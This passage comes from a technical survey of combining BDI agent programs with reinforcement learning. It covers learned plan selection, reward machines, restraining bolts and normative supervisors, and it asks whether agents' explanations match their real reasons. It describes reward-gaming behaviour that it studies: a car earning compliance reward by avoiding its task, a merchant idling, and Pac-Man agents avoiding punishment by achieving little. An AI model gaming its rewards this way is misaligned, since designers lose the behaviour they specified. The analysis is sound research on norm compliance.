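Another 46 papers use machine learning to represent beliefs, and 81 of the 98 deal with belief representation, planning or both. The survey's text and table disagree on some counts. The text gives six papers on representing desires, but the table lists fifteen and the text later describes all fifteen, so fifteen is the better figure. For planning, the text gives 62 papers and the table appears to list 58.

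The survey also covers many systems that their designers never called BDI agents, because Agiollo and Omicini included a system if they could match its parts to beliefs, goals or plans. Half of the 98 papers use large language models.

They suggest that researchers have avoided using learning for the options and filtering steps because these steps need output that someone can check, which learned models rarely provide. This helps with explanation. As long as people write the rules by which an agent adopts its goals, an explanation such as "I was delivering a parcel" names a goal that was selected using those rules rather than learned values. The three papers on filtering are exceptions, because they use neural networks that filter implicitly.

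Only 25 of the 98 systems can update their learned models while in use. The others stay fixed after training, so a robot that learned to avoid a slow lift would keep avoiding it after the lift was repaired, and its explanation would be based on outdated experience.

### Learning when a plan works

A context written by a programmer is either true or false, and it may leave out something important. For example, the robot's plan to take the lift applies whenever the lift works, even at nine in the morning when people crowd into it on every floor.

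In 2010, Singh and colleagues used decision trees to estimate how likely each plan was to succeed, and the agent updated the trees from its own experience. A decision tree is a series of tests on the situation that leads to an estimate. For the lift plan, the first test might be whether it is before ten o'clock, and the next whether the parcel is bulky. For a bulky parcel at nine, the estimate might be 3 successes in 12 attempts.

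An agent can read this out almost unchanged: "With bulky parcels before ten, the lift plan has worked 3 times out of 12." A Q-value offers nothing comparable. The tree still does not contain the reason for the failures, so the robot could report that the plan usually fails with bulky parcels early in the morning, but not that the lift was full.

Failures can also mislead the learner. Suppose the delivery plan includes the subgoal of opening a door, and the robot picks a bad way to open it. The delivery fails even though the delivery plan was sound, and a simple learner rates the plan lower. Early in training, the robot still chooses badly at every level, so its records will contain many such failures.

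The robot therefore needs to judge how far to trust its records. Singh, Sardina and colleagues introduced a confidence measure for this in a 2011 follow-up, *Integrating Learning into a BDI Agent for Environments with Changing Dynamics*. The agent uses the measure to adjust how much it relies on what it has learned, and can in principle relearn as often as its surroundings change. They designed the method to handle complex plan libraries, which earlier proposals had not managed, and demonstrated it on an energy management controller.

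An agent's confidence in its estimates also affects how it should explain its choices. An agent that has little confidence in its estimates yet has to try plans partly to see what happens, so a truthful explanation would be "I wanted to find out whether the stairs work."

### Learning which plan to pick

When several plans apply, a designer can let the agent learn a value for each one. Suppose the robot's values for the lift plan and the stairs plan both start at 0, with a learning rate of 0.5. Each delivery ends when the parcel arrives, so there is no later reward to add, and the Q-learning update becomes:

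new value = old value + 0.5 × (reward − old value)

The reward is minus the length of the trip in minutes. A lift trip takes 10 minutes, mostly waiting, and a trip by the stairs takes 6. The robot tries each plan twice:

| | Lift | Stairs |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0 |
| After one trip each | −5 | −3 |
| After two trips each | −7.5 | −4.5 |

On the next delivery the lift works and the stairs are open, so both plans apply. The robot takes the stairs because that plan's value, −4.5, is higher than the lift plan's, −7.5.

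If asked why it is on the stairs, the robot can give its goal ("I am delivering a parcel") and its belief ("the stairs are open"). Both statements are true and both played a part in the choice, but they cannot explain why it took the stairs instead of the lift, because it had the same goal and an equally good belief about the lift. That choice depended on the two numbers. If the lift had been out of order, only the stairs plan would have applied, and "the lift is broken" would have explained the whole choice.

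The values are still moving from 0 towards −10 for the lift and −6 for the stairs, so they are not average trip times. Translating them into "the stairs are faster" would give a true explanation here, but the same method can give a false one. If the robot had taken the lift once and the stairs three times, the values would be −5 for the lift and −5.25 for the stairs. The robot would then choose the lift, but "the lift is faster" would be false, because its only lift trip took longer than any of its trips by the stairs. It would prefer the lift because it had tried it less often, which a bystander would not guess from the numbers.

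Wan, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Extending the BDI Model with Q-learning in Uncertain Environment*, built an agent that learns to choose among plans in Jason, a widely used interpreter for BDI programs. If only one plan matches the event, the agent uses it. If several match, it tries them, records the total reward of each run, and then picks the best plan so far more than 90% of the time. As written, the procedure ranks plans by their highest total reward from any single run, so one lucky four-minute ride in the lift would beat any number of six-minute climbs. This is a poor way to choose, but it does let the robot give a readable reason, that the lift once took only four minutes.

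Q-learning itself comes in when no plan matches. The agent explores, learns Q-values, and turns the best sequence of actions it has found into a new plan. Wan and colleagues tested this in a small maze, with a reward of 10 at the exit, −10 at obstacles and −1 in every other cell. After 1,000 iterations the agent added this plan to its library:

```
out_maze : X = 0 and Y = 0
  ← right; down; down; right; down
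```

The agent adds one plan for each task. According to Wan and colleagues, the learner in Feliu's *Use of Reinforcement Learning (RL) for Plan Generation* (2013) instead produced plans for individual states, so a large problem could add too many plans to the library.

The stored plan is easy to read, but it contains little information about why the route is good. Its context includes only the starting cell, so the plan would still apply if someone moved a wall. The plan also leaves out the Q-values used to select its steps, so the agent could explain the third step only by saying that it comes after the second.

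The values may not agree with the plan. After moving right and down, the agent is in cell (1,1), and the plan then takes it down again. But Wan and colleagues report values for that cell of 14.3 for going right and −4.6 for going down. This is presumably a labelling error, but nobody could have found it by reading the plan alone, because the plan looks sensible.

Programmers can also write preferences down. In *Situational Preferences for BDI Plans*, Padgham and Singh observe that programmers often make a plan's context too strict so that the agent will use a better plan instead. The robot's designer might allow the stairs only when the lift is broken. The robot then cannot use the stairs as a backup when the lift is slow, and the stairs plan contains information that belongs in the lift plan. Padgham and Singh let the programmer state what makes a plan more or less desirable in a given situation.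 A robot with the preference "avoid the lift when the lobby is crowded" could give that as its reason for taking the stairs, but only if someone had anticipated a crowded lobby.

### Learning the content of a plan

In 2019, Michael Bosello and Alessandro Ricci presented Jason-RL, an extension of Jason in which agents can learn the behaviour within a plan. Plans that the programmer writes in full are called hard plans. For soft plans, the programmer specifies only what the agent should learn, and RL supplies the behaviour. Both kinds are in the same library, and a hard plan can call a soft one.

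The programmer describes the learning problem in the terms of the BDI program. In his thesis, Bosello illustrates this with an agent that has to find its way across a grid:

| In reinforcement learning | In Jason-RL | In the grid example |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | a chosen subset of the agent's beliefs | the agent's position |
| Action | a plan marked as usable for the goal | move up, down, left or right |
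| Reward | a "motivational rule" about beliefs | 10 at the finish, −1 elsewhere |
| End of an episode | a "terminal rule" about beliefs | the agent believes it is at the finish |
| Policy | a soft plan | how to reach the finish |

A soft plan can also have a context. The program can check the learner's expected return, the total reward it expects from the current state, and use the soft plan only if that return is high enough. Otherwise the agent can use another plan or practise more. Bosello's example sets the threshold at 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent two steps from the finish can expect at most −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, so a working program would need a lower threshold for most of the grid. An agent with such a test could give a reason in words, though one that rests on a learned value: "I did not use the route I learned, because I do not expect it to go well from here."

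Bosello tested the framework on a simulated one-tenth-scale racing car, on a track with an intersection and two possible destinations, End 1 and End 2. In the hard plan for End 1, the car follows the street to the intersection, turns left, and follows the street again. For End 2, it goes straight on at the intersection. The steps "follow the street", "turn left" and "go forward" are soft plans, which the car learned by deep RL. If the car ends up in the wrong place, other hard plans return it to the start of that stretch to try again.

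The car learned all three soft plans and could reach both destinations. Bosello expected an agent using RL alone to need more training or perhaps to fail, because RL has difficulty with long sequences of decisions, but left the comparison to future work. A physical car also learned to drive round a simple track in three hours. The track had no intersection and the car used no BDI program, so this test covered only the RL part of the approach.

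The simulated car keeps the choice of road unusually separate from the steering. The soft plan for following the street gives the learner only distance readings from a laser scanner, and the other two soft plans use the same code under different names. The destination can therefore affect the steering only through the hard plan, which chooses the soft plan to run. "I am turning left because I am going to End 1" faithfully explains the choice of road, but the car has only a neural network's output to explain why it steered right at a particular moment.

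The name of a soft plan may not describe what the agent does. The programmer chose the label "turn left", but a reward of 50 for reaching the correct area and −50 for reaching a wrong one shaped the behaviour. Early in training, the car may drive straight on while carrying out its intention to turn left, in which case "I am turning left" describes what the programmer hoped the car would learn.

### Rewards from the agent's own goals

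In textbook RL, the environment supplies the reward, and the agent has no information about what the reward is for. Bosello's motivational rules move the reward inside the agent, so the agent can connect each reward to the goal it is pursuing. Ah-Hwee Tan and colleagues explored this idea earlier in a series of systems based on FALCON, a neural network that learns by reinforcement.

In the earliest of these papers, *A hybrid architecture combining reactive plan execution and reactive learning*, Karim, Sonenberg and Tan (2006) aimed at something close to explanation. They argued that learners store knowledge at too low a level for an agent or a human expert to examine it easily. They combined FALCON with JACK, a BDI system, so that the agent could learn and still use knowledge in a more understandable form.

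*Planning with iFALCON* (Subagdja and Tan, 2008) instead describes a whole BDI agent built as a neural network, which stores its plans in its connection weights and was tried on a block-stacking puzzle. Somebody has to decode the weights before anyone can read the plans.

*A self-organizing neural architecture integrating desire, intention and reinforcement learning* (Tan, Feng and Ong, 2010) combines two networks. The first reacts to the current situation and learns which actions bring reward. The second tracks the first's actions and learns to associate sequences of them with goals and situations. These sequences serve as plans, and an agent following one does not have to sense its surroundings at every step.

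In *A hybrid agent architecture integrating desire, intention and reinforcement learning* (Tan, Ong and Tapanuj, 2011), the agent also keeps explicit goals and learns with reference to them, so it does not rely on an external reward signal. According to Bosello, if the agent has no plan for a situation, it follows the suggestions of the reactive network. If these lead to the goal, it stores the starting state, the goal and the sequence of actions as a new plan. After each use, it raises or lowers its confidence in the plan according to the result.

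In tests on crossing a minefield, both systems learned plans efficiently and performed robustly by combining planned and reactive actions. To explain an action of either kind, the agent can name its goal. If it was following a stored plan, it can also name the plan and its confidence in it, whereas the choice of a reactive action comes straight from the network.

An explicit goal helps people interpret a learned value because the agent can report what the value is about. If the delivery robot computes its own reward from the goal "deliver quickly", people can tell that a value of −4.5 relates to speed. With an external reward, they would have to guess even that. But the goal does not explain why one plan was better than another. In this example, it would not show that the robot lost time waiting for the lift.

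### MASPY

A recent example of the combination is MASPY, a framework for writing BDI agents in Python, the language of most machine-learning tools. *Towards the Integration of Reinforcement Learning into MASPY* (Mellado, Borges and colleagues, 2025) adds a module that trains agents with Q-learning or the closely related SARSA. The designer describes the states, the transitions between them, the actions and the rewards, and the module builds a table of Q-values.

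Their test is a toy problem in which a robot has to move two objects from a shelf into two boxes. Object 1 belongs in box 1 and object 2 in box 2. The robot receives a reward of 5 for putting an object in the right box and −5 for the wrong one. After 1,000 training episodes, it had learned to put both objects where they belong.

Some differences between the Q-values in Mellado and colleagues' table mean little. At the start, moving object 1 to its box has a value of 7.32 and moving object 2 to its box has a value of 5.50, so the robot moves object 1 first. But it receives a reward of 5 for each object in either order, so with enough training the two values would be equal.

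In four states, one correct move finishes the task and earns exactly 5, but the learned values of these moves are 4.52, 3.74, 1.50 and 1.13. The lowest two belong to states in which the robot has already put an object in the wrong box. It had probably visited those states less often, so the values had moved less far from 0. If the robot explained that it moved object 1 first because that was better, the explanation would match its learned values but be wrong about the task.

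A second demonstration in *MASPY* (Mellado, Neres and colleagues, 2026) combines learned and programmed behaviour. Several agents look for a target on a grid with obstacles, and each perceives only its own position. Each agent first trains separately for 2,000 episodes, deliberately too few to learn the whole route. It then has two plans for the goal "move". One needs only the agent's position and takes the best action in the Q-table. The other also needs a belief about where the target is, and uses A*, a standard search method, to find the shortest route on the map the agent has built so far.

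The agents tell each other about obstacles and paths. When one reaches the target, it broadcasts the location, and the others can switch from the learned plan to the search. If a move fails, the agent records the blocked path and searches again. Mellado and colleagues argue that combining partial training with symbolic reasoning saves effort and still gives optimal behaviour, but the demonstration includes no performance figures.

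Before the switch, an agent can explain its choices only by citing the Q-table. Once it knows the target's location, it can say, "I am going right because the target is over there and the way down is blocked." Both reasons are beliefs it used in the search.

An agent's Q-values may also contain information that its beliefs lack. Before the broadcast, the agent has no belief about the target's location, so it would answer "I do not know where the target is." But it trained on that map, and if the training rewarded it for reaching the target, its Q-values already favour moves in the right direction. The answer would be misleading about the agent as a whole, even though it accurately describes the belief base.

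Both plans apply once the target is known, because the learned plan requires only a position. The conditions alone therefore do not explain why the agent searches. The search plan comes first in the program, and the agent presumably picks it for that reason, as an agent written in Gwendolen would.

### BDI logic and BDI programs

Jason, JACK and MASPY take their vocabulary from the same tradition as the logics of Cohen and Levesque and of Rao and Georgeff. Agiollo and Omicini distinguish three senses of BDI: a philosophical account of human planning, a modal logic with possible worlds, and a family of programming tools. They describe the tools as conforming to the logic, which overstates the connection, because a typical BDI program contains no possible worlds and never evaluates a modal operator.

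*BDI Agent Architectures* (de Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan, 2020) describes a BDI program as consisting of initial beliefs, sometimes initial goals, and rules for when to use each plan. In Jason, the beliefs are facts and rules much like those of the logic-programming language Prolog. To find out whether the lift works, the agent looks for a matching fact or derives one from its rules. The wumpus agent is unusual in evaluating a belief operator instead.

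Goals differ even more. In the logic, a goal is a statement that the agent wants to be true, such as "the parcel is in room 12". In many agent languages, a goal is closer to the name of a task. The event "deliver" triggers a plan, and the agent counts the goal as achieved once it finishes the last step, even if the parcel fell off on the way. *Planning in BDI agents*, another survey, reports that only a small subset of agent languages can reason about goals as states to reach without planning from scratch.

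Programmers can write the missing check themselves. In Bosello's car, when the soft plan for following the street ends, a hard plan compares the car's position with the point it was supposed to reach, and tries again if they differ. Another goal in the same program could still lack such a check.

Commitment also differs between the pseudo-code and a running Jason program. In Bosello's pseudo-code, the agent leaves a plan when the intention has succeeded or become impossible, which matches Cohen and Levesque's persistent goals. But in Jason, if a plan fails and the programmer has not specified what to do next, the agent drops the goal even if it could still achieve it.

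When a robot running such a program says "I intend to deliver the parcel", it is carrying out a delivery plan. The statement is accurate, and it answers the bystander's question better than a Q-value would. But a listener who takes "intend" in Bratman's sense will also expect the robot to look for another way up if the stairs are blocked, and whether it does depends on what the programmer wrote.

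## Writing rules about time into the reward

Some rules govern the order of an agent's actions. Suppose the delivery robot leaves a building through a door that locks behind it, and its rule is "do not open the door before collecting the key". The robot's position does not show whether it has the key, so a reward that depends only on position and action is the same for a permitted exit and a forbidden one. To solve this, researchers write the rule in temporal logic and compile it into a small state machine that tracks the relevant history.

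### The key and the door

With U for "until", the rule is:

¬door U key

Here "door" means that the robot opens the door, and "key" that it collects the key. The formula belongs to LTLf, a linear temporal logic for sequences of events that end, such as a training episode. A program can translate any LTLf formula into a deterministic finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states that moves between them according to what happens at each step. This rule needs three states:

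| State of the automaton | If the robot collects the key | If the robot opens the door |
|---|---|---|
| Key missing | moves to "rule satisfied" | moves to "rule broken" |
| Rule satisfied | stays | stays |
| Rule broken | stays | stays |

The designer adds the automaton's state to the agent's own state, so the learner sees a pair such as (cell by the door, key missing). The designer also attaches rewards or punishments to the automaton's transitions. Because the pair contains all the history that the rule depends on, the result is an ordinary Markov decision process, and Q-learning works on it unchanged.

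Suppose the robot is in the cell next to the door and the key lies two cells behind it. Opening the door earns 10 and ends the episode, opening it without the key also costs 20, and the discount factor is 0.9. Once the robot has learned the task, the same cell has two sets of Q-values:

| In the cell by the door | Open the door | Step back |
|---|---|---|
| Key missing | 10 − 20 = −10 | 0.9⁴ × 10 = 6.56 |
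| Key collected | 10 | 0.9² × 10 = 8.1 |

Without the key, the robot steps back because fetching the key delays the reward of 10 by only four steps. With the key, the robot opens the door because stepping back would waste two steps. If the learner could not see the automaton's state, the cell would have a single row in the table. A robot that always took the action with the highest value would then do the same thing on both visits, either opening the door too early or never opening it.

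Reward machines, another popular method, also put rewards on the transitions of an automaton. In *RLAF* (2025), events such as "wood", "key" and "factory" move the machine forward, and the agent earns 5 for each subgoal it completes in the right order and 10 for finishing the task. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) explains that each state of the machine records how far the agent has got.

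### Restraining bolts

*Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) uses this construction to impose rules on an agent that already has its own task. The term "restraining bolt" comes from a device in *Star Wars* that keeps droids obedient. In the paper, it means a set of LTLf formulas, each with a reward that the agent receives for satisfying it.

Their main addition is that the bolt and the agent can observe different things. In one example, a robot serves drinks and snacks at a party. It knows where it is and where the items and people are, but it cannot recognise anyone or remember who has received what. The bolt tracks each guest's identity, age and items received, and its rule is that the robot must serve everyone exactly one drink and one snack, with no alcohol for minors. The bolt passes the robot only the extra rewards and the states of the automata.

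De Giacomo and colleagues prove that an agent can learn an optimal policy from its own observations and these automaton states. However, the proof seems to assume that the features only the bolt can detect do not further affect what happens next. This is reasonable in their party example, where the guests sit in fixed places. If guests changed seats between parties, the bolt could detect which seat had a child in it, but the robot could not.

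In the video game Breakout, the bolt required the agent to clear the columns of bricks from left to right. Two agents with different abilities learned to do this under the same bolt. One could only move its paddle and trained for an hour, while the other could also shoot at the bricks and trained for five minutes on a slightly larger wall. A simulated robot also learned to visit coloured cells in a prescribed order, and the party robot learned to make its four deliveries to two guests in about a minute. These experiments show that agents can learn such rules, but not how reliably, because De Giacomo and colleagues set the training times long enough that the agents always learned a compliant policy.

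The method does not guarantee that a trained agent will obey the rules. If two rules conflict, the agent maximises its total reward, so the outcome depends on the reward sizes the designer chose.

### Punishing violations

Rewarding an agent for obeying a rule works badly when the rule is conditional. AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), a summary by the researchers who found the problem, gives the example of a rule that cars must stop if there are pedestrians at a crossing. In logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false, so a car earns the reward whenever there are no pedestrians. It may learn to drive around collecting rewards instead of reaching its destination.

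*Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) shows that there may be no reward that solves this. In its example, a merchant earns 50 for gathering wood or ore and 100 for each item sold at a market, and must not take wood from trees. The merchant starts in a dangerous area. It can fight its way out, or it can make 15 useless attempts to escape, collecting the reward for compliance each time, until the episode ends with a penalty of 50. With a discount factor of 0.9, the merchant obeys the rule about wood only if the reward for compliance is above 103.14, but it goes to the market only if that reward is below 59.99.

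Their normative restraining bolt punishes violations instead. It follows an idea that Alan Ross Anderson put forward in 1958 for reducing deontic logic to the logic of necessity, in which breaking an obligation necessarily leads to a sanction. For the key and the door, the formula that triggers the punishment is:

¬key U door

This is true only if the robot opens the door while the key is missing. The original formula, ¬door U key, also requires the robot to collect the key eventually. Under the new one, a robot that never collects the key or opens the door breaks no rule, but it earns no reward for this.

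The bolt resets the automaton after a violation so that it can punish the agent again. For rules that apply until a deadline or an event, like the one about the key, the automaton returns to its state just before the violation. If the episode continued after the door opened, the automaton would therefore return to "key missing", and its state would no longer show that the robot had broken the rule.

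The resets matter for contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply when an agent has broken another obligation. One set of norms required the merchant to avoid dangerous areas (with a punishment of 5) and to give up its goods if attacked in one (with a punishment of 120). The merchant had to cross the first dangerous area, where it gave up its goods, but it avoided a second one even though it could have gathered more there. Without the reset, it would have had no reason to avoid the second area.

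The bolt treats a permission as an exception by adding a reward that cancels the punishment. When the merchant was permitted to take wood only if it had none, it took wood once. Neufeld and colleagues chose all the punishments by trial and error, so the outcome of conflicts between norms still depended on hand-picked numbers.

### Ranking the norms

The ordered normative restraining bolt lets the designer rank the norms and computes the punishments from the ranking. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, use multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL), in which an agent learns separate Q-values for each objective. Here each norm is an objective, with a reward of −1 for every violation. The agent chooses the action with the highest value of:

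Q_task + r₁ · Q₁ + r₂ · Q₂ + …

where Q₁ is minus the expected discounted number of violations of the first norm, and r₁ is the punishment for each one.

The algorithm first computes the policies that are optimal under some choice of punishments. From these it picks the one that breaks the top norm as little as possible, then the second norm as little as possible given that, and so on down the ranking, with the agent's own task last. It then uses linear programming to find the smallest punishments that make this policy optimal. Neufeld and colleagues prove that an agent that learns an optimal policy under these punishments will follow the ranking.

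In the main test, the merchant's top norm was to reach the market before sunset, and its second was to avoid dangerous areas. Every route to the market passed through at least one dangerous area. With only the second norm, the merchant circled near its home until the episode ended. With both norms, it crossed one dangerous area but avoided another that would have led to more resources.

The algorithm set the punishments at 15.5 for missing sunset and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area, so the more important norm had the smaller punishment. This can happen because the size of a punishment depends on what the agent could gain by breaking the norm. A user who saw only these numbers would probably misjudge which norm was more important.

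The designer can also switch a norm off by setting its punishment to 0, without repeating the most demanding part of the computation. In another test, a permission to take wood took effect after 15 steps. The merchant left the first tree alone, took wood from the second, and then obeyed the ban again.

Computing the punishments for two norms on a small map in the sunset test took about 2.5 hours on a machine with up to 256 GB of memory. A strict ranking also cannot account for every good reason to break a norm. In *Built to Behave*, Tulcan (2026) therefore proposes a version that treats norms as arising from human values and permits a violation when those values justify it.

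### Pac-Man with norms

Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (July 2026) extended normative restraining bolts to neural networks in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*. They used two standard methods: deep Q-networks (DQN), which estimate Q-values, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts the policy directly. The network receives a description of the game and one input per automaton state, set to 1 if the automaton is in that state and 0 otherwise.

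They also replaced the strict ranking. If a self-driving car's top norm is to avoid collisions, a strict ranking keeps it in the garage, because any trip carries some risk. Their method instead tries out many combinations of punishments, trains policies with each, and scores the results by:

average score / highest possible score + Σ bʷ × (share of possible violations avoided)

The sum is over the norms, and w is larger for more important ones. A very large b comes close to a strict ranking, while a smaller b lets a large improvement on a minor norm outweigh a slight loss on a major one. The researchers used b = 10 and tried 100 combinations for each set of norms. In one set, raising b brought only marginal gains on the top norm and many more violations of the lower one.

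The agent plays in a small maze with two ghosts, which it can eat for 200 points each for a short time after eating a power pellet. The "vegan" norm forbids eating ghosts. The "vegetarian" set adds permission to eat the blue one. The "hungry" norm requires the agent to eat a ghost before its score reaches 100, which conflicts with "vegan" and ranks above it. Each row averages 20 trained policies, with 10,000 games each:

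| Norms | Method | Violations per game | Games won | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | DQN | 3.71 (counted as "vegan") | 84% | 1,490 |
| Vegan | DQN | 0.009 | 93% | 869 |
| Vegetarian | DQN | 0.053 | 90% | 1,214 |
| Hungry | PPO | 0.056 | 83% | 1,441 |
| Hungry and vegan | PPO | hungry 0.036, vegan 1.03 | 82% | 909 |
| Hungry and vegan | DQN | hungry 0.41, vegan 0.09 | 18% | 44 |

PPO handled the conflict almost as the ranking required, by eating about one ghost per game. DQN, trained with the same punishments, broke the top norm in 41% of games. It ate a ghost in at most 9% of them, so about half of its games must have ended with no ghost eaten and a score below 100. Such games break neither norm, much as the idle merchant complied by staying put. Punishing violations removes the reward for idleness, but an agent can still avoid punishment by achieving very little.

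The results are much stronger when there is no conflict. With "vegan", DQN and PPO both had far fewer violations per game than two rival methods (0.06 and 0.19), although Neufeld and colleagues used more training data. DQN agents that learned from images of the game also obeyed "vegan" and, less reliably, "vegetarian" and "hungry". Training on images failed for the sets that combined "hungry" with other norms, because the punishment for not eating a ghost comes long after the agent had the chance to eat one.

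In *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) also use automata to detect violations and turn them into penalties, but they balance the penalties against the task with a Lagrangian method, a standard technique for optimising under constraints. They report fewer safety violations and competitive performance in tests that included CARLA, a driving simulator.

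### What the automaton's state explains

If someone asks the robot why it turned away from the door, it can answer, "The key is still missing." The automaton's state is one of the policy's inputs, so the answer refers to information the robot used. A designer still has to put the state into words, especially when the agent cannot observe the facts behind that state, as with the party robot.

The answer also depends on the labels the automaton uses to track what has happened. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler assume these labels are correct, and warn that errors would lead to missed or undeserved punishments. If a label were wrong, the robot would correctly report why it acted but be mistaken about the key, just as it would with a wrong belief.

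Even when the automaton's state is correct, it does not show how the learner weighed the rule against the reward. Suppose the punishment for opening the door without the key is 5 instead of 20, so breaking the rule is worth 10 − 5 = 5. If the key is three cells away, fetching it is worth 0.9⁶ × 10 = 5.31, and the robot obeys. If the key is four cells away, fetching it is worth 4.30, and the robot breaks the rule, although the automaton is in the state "key missing" in both cases.

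The state also doesn't help explain why an agent avoids something that is allowed. Under the vegetarian norms, PPO agents ate the permitted blue ghost only 0.73 times per game, compared with 1.90 for DQN. Neufeld and colleagues think PPO probably had trouble telling the ghosts apart. An agent that cited the ban on eating ghosts would be giving the wrong reason for avoiding the blue one.

The ordered bolt keeps separate Q-values for the task and for each norm, so the robot could explain more of the trade-off. With the original punishment of 20, it could say, "Opening the door now would earn me 3.44 more, but it would break the rule about the key, and the punishment for that is 20." The bolt's designers do not generate such explanations. The deep-learning version loses this advantage because it combines everything into one reward, as standard deep RL software does not support several objectives.

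There is also a philosophical objection to calling the rule the agent's reason. In *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations*, the philosopher Daniel Kelly describes a driver who loves speed but keeps to 55 miles an hour to avoid a ticket, and speeds up on a road without police. Kelly calls this an incentivized norm, whereas a person follows an internalized norm for its own sake. The robot seems to resemble this driver, because the punishment made obedience more rewarding. How people come to follow norms is not obvious either, and *A Common Framework for Theories of Norm Compliance* (Morris and Cushman, 2018) uses reinforcement learning to compare the competing theories.

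Unlike the driver, the trained robot does not check whether anyone will punish it. If its learning has stopped, it will go on fetching the key after the punishments end. But it does check the automaton's state at every step, and if someone changed that state to "rule satisfied" while the key was still missing, the robot would open the door at once. The rule therefore shapes each choice, and "the key is still missing" faithfully explains why the robot behaves differently with and without the key. It does not explain why the robot obeys the rule at all, which depends on the size of the punishment during training. With a shield, by contrast, the robot would keep the door shut however much reward it could get by opening it.

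## Filtering actions by obligations and explaining the filter

The shield that keeps the door shut enforces a single rule, but traffic law or a company's code of conduct contains many, with definitions, exceptions and conflicts. Sometimes every available action breaks one of them. *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2021) presents a filter for such sets of rules. *Normative Narrator* (Neufeld and van Berkel, 2026) extends the filter to explain why it allowed one action and blocked another.

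### The normative supervisor

The supervisor works with an agent that has already learned its policy. At each step it receives the current state and the possible actions, determines which actions comply with the norms, and passes only those to the agent. The agent then takes the one with the highest Q-value.

A regulative norm makes something obligatory, forbidden or permitted. A constitutive norm has the form "X counts as Y in context C", and it connects the words in the regulative norms to things the agent can detect or do. In the "vegan" version of Pac-Man, the ban on eating ghosts is regulative, but Pac-Man has no action called "eat". It can only move in four directions or stop. A constitutive norm therefore states that going north counts as eating a ghost if the ghost is scared (and so edible) and within reach of the cell to the north. From this the supervisor derives a ban on the move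 itself:

ghost scared ∧ ghost in reach to the north ∧ Obl ¬eat ⇒ Obl ¬north

*Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (Neufeld, 2024) gives a more everyday example. A hospital forbids violating patients' privacy. Opening a certain file breaks this rule only if a constitutive norm makes opening it count as violating privacy. It is a brute fact that someone opened the file, since this holds whatever rules people have made, but the privacy violation is an institutional fact, which depends on such rules.

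The double arrow in the formula marks a defeasible rule, one that holds unless something overrides it. The supervisor uses a defeasible deontic logic and a theorem prover called SPINdle. To prove an obligation, SPINdle must find a rule for it whose conditions hold, and every rule for the opposite must either fail to apply or be overridden by a stronger rule. Permissions are rules that can block an obligation but cannot create one.

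If no action complies, the supervisor scores each action by the number of norms it complies with minus the number it violates, and selects the one with the highest score. If several tie, the learned policy chooses among them. A vegan Pac-Man trapped between two scared ghosts therefore eats one of them, choosing the move with the higher Q-value.

In tests of 100 games each, a policy that had learned to hunt scared ghosts ate 1.7 of them per game without the supervisor and none with it. With the supervisor, it also won slightly more often (92% of games instead of 87%), but its average score fell from 1,504 to 1,212. In the "vegetarian" version, which protects only the blue ghost, the same policy ate 0.01 blue ghosts per game, or one in the whole test. According to logs of the violations, this could happen when, for example, Pac-Man ate a power pellet and the blue ghost in the same move. The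 ghost is not yet scared when the supervisor checks the move, so the ban does not apply.

Neufeld and colleagues responded by adding a norm against entering the four places in the maze where such violations could occur, and Pac-Man then ate no blue ghosts. This shows that a designer can easily revise the norms without retraining the agent, but one ghost fewer in 100 games is weak evidence that the new norm worked. The new norm also makes the agent's reasons harder to follow. Pac-Man could truthfully report that it turned back because the area ahead was forbidden, but the norms do not include the reason for the ban, which is to protect blue ghosts.

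### From a score to a count of violations

Because the supervisor is separate from the learner, the agent cannot take the norms into account when planning or learn to avoid situations in which it will have to break one. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, therefore used the supervisor during training to decide which actions to punish. That version could not handle contrary-to-duty obligations or determine which of two forbidden actions was worse. Two years later, Neufeld solved both problems by counting the violations each action causes. The narrator uses such a count.

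The narrator replaces the theorem prover with deolingo, a solver for deontic answer set programming. In answer set programming, a programmer writes facts and rules, and the solver computes which sets of conclusions they support. Deolingo's logic adds obligations and prohibitions, and it has two forms of negation. Explicit negation states that something is false, while default negation states only that nothing shows it to be true. With both, a programmer can write a default obligation, which holds unless there is a permission to the contrary:

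no permission for ¬p can be derived → Obl p

An unfulfilled obligation can also serve as the condition of another rule, which is how the narrator represents contrary-to-duty obligations.

In every new state, the narrator goes through these steps:

1. For each possible action, a labeller lists the facts that will be true if the agent takes it, such as "the taxi is moving towards the shelter".
2. Deolingo combines these facts with background knowledge and the norms, and derives which obligations and prohibitions hold.
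3. The narrator counts the violations.
4. It keeps the actions with the fewest violations.
5. If several actions remain and they all break at least one norm, it can compare the values behind the broken norms. Programmers supply a ranking of these values, and the narrator keeps the actions that do not oppose the most important one.

The count for an action a is:

Viol(a) = number of obligations it leaves unmet + number of prohibitions it breaks

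Programmers can attach a plain English sentence to each norm. A companion tool, xclingo, traces which rules led to a conclusion and prints the sentences attached to them. Explanations therefore come from the same rules and facts that the filter uses.

The narrator can also run during training without restricting the agent. Instead, it adds a punishment whenever the agent takes an action the filter would have removed, much as a restraining bolt does.

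### The taxi and the hurricane

Neufeld and van Berkel tested the narrator in a standard RL problem in which a taxi picks up a passenger in a maze and earns a reward for dropping the passenger off at the right place. They added rain that can turn into a hurricane, a shelter, and a home that may be at risk of flooding. Three constitutive norms define the terms: a hurricane counts as an emergency, being at the shelter counts as being safe, and so does being at home if there is no risk of a flood. The obligations are:

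| Condition | The taxi must | Value promoted |
|---|---|---|
| It has a passenger | be at the destination (by default) | Duty |
| It has a passenger but is not at the destination | head for the destination | Duty |
| There is an emergency | be at a safe place | Safety |
| There is an emergency and it is not at a safe place | head for a safe place | Safety |

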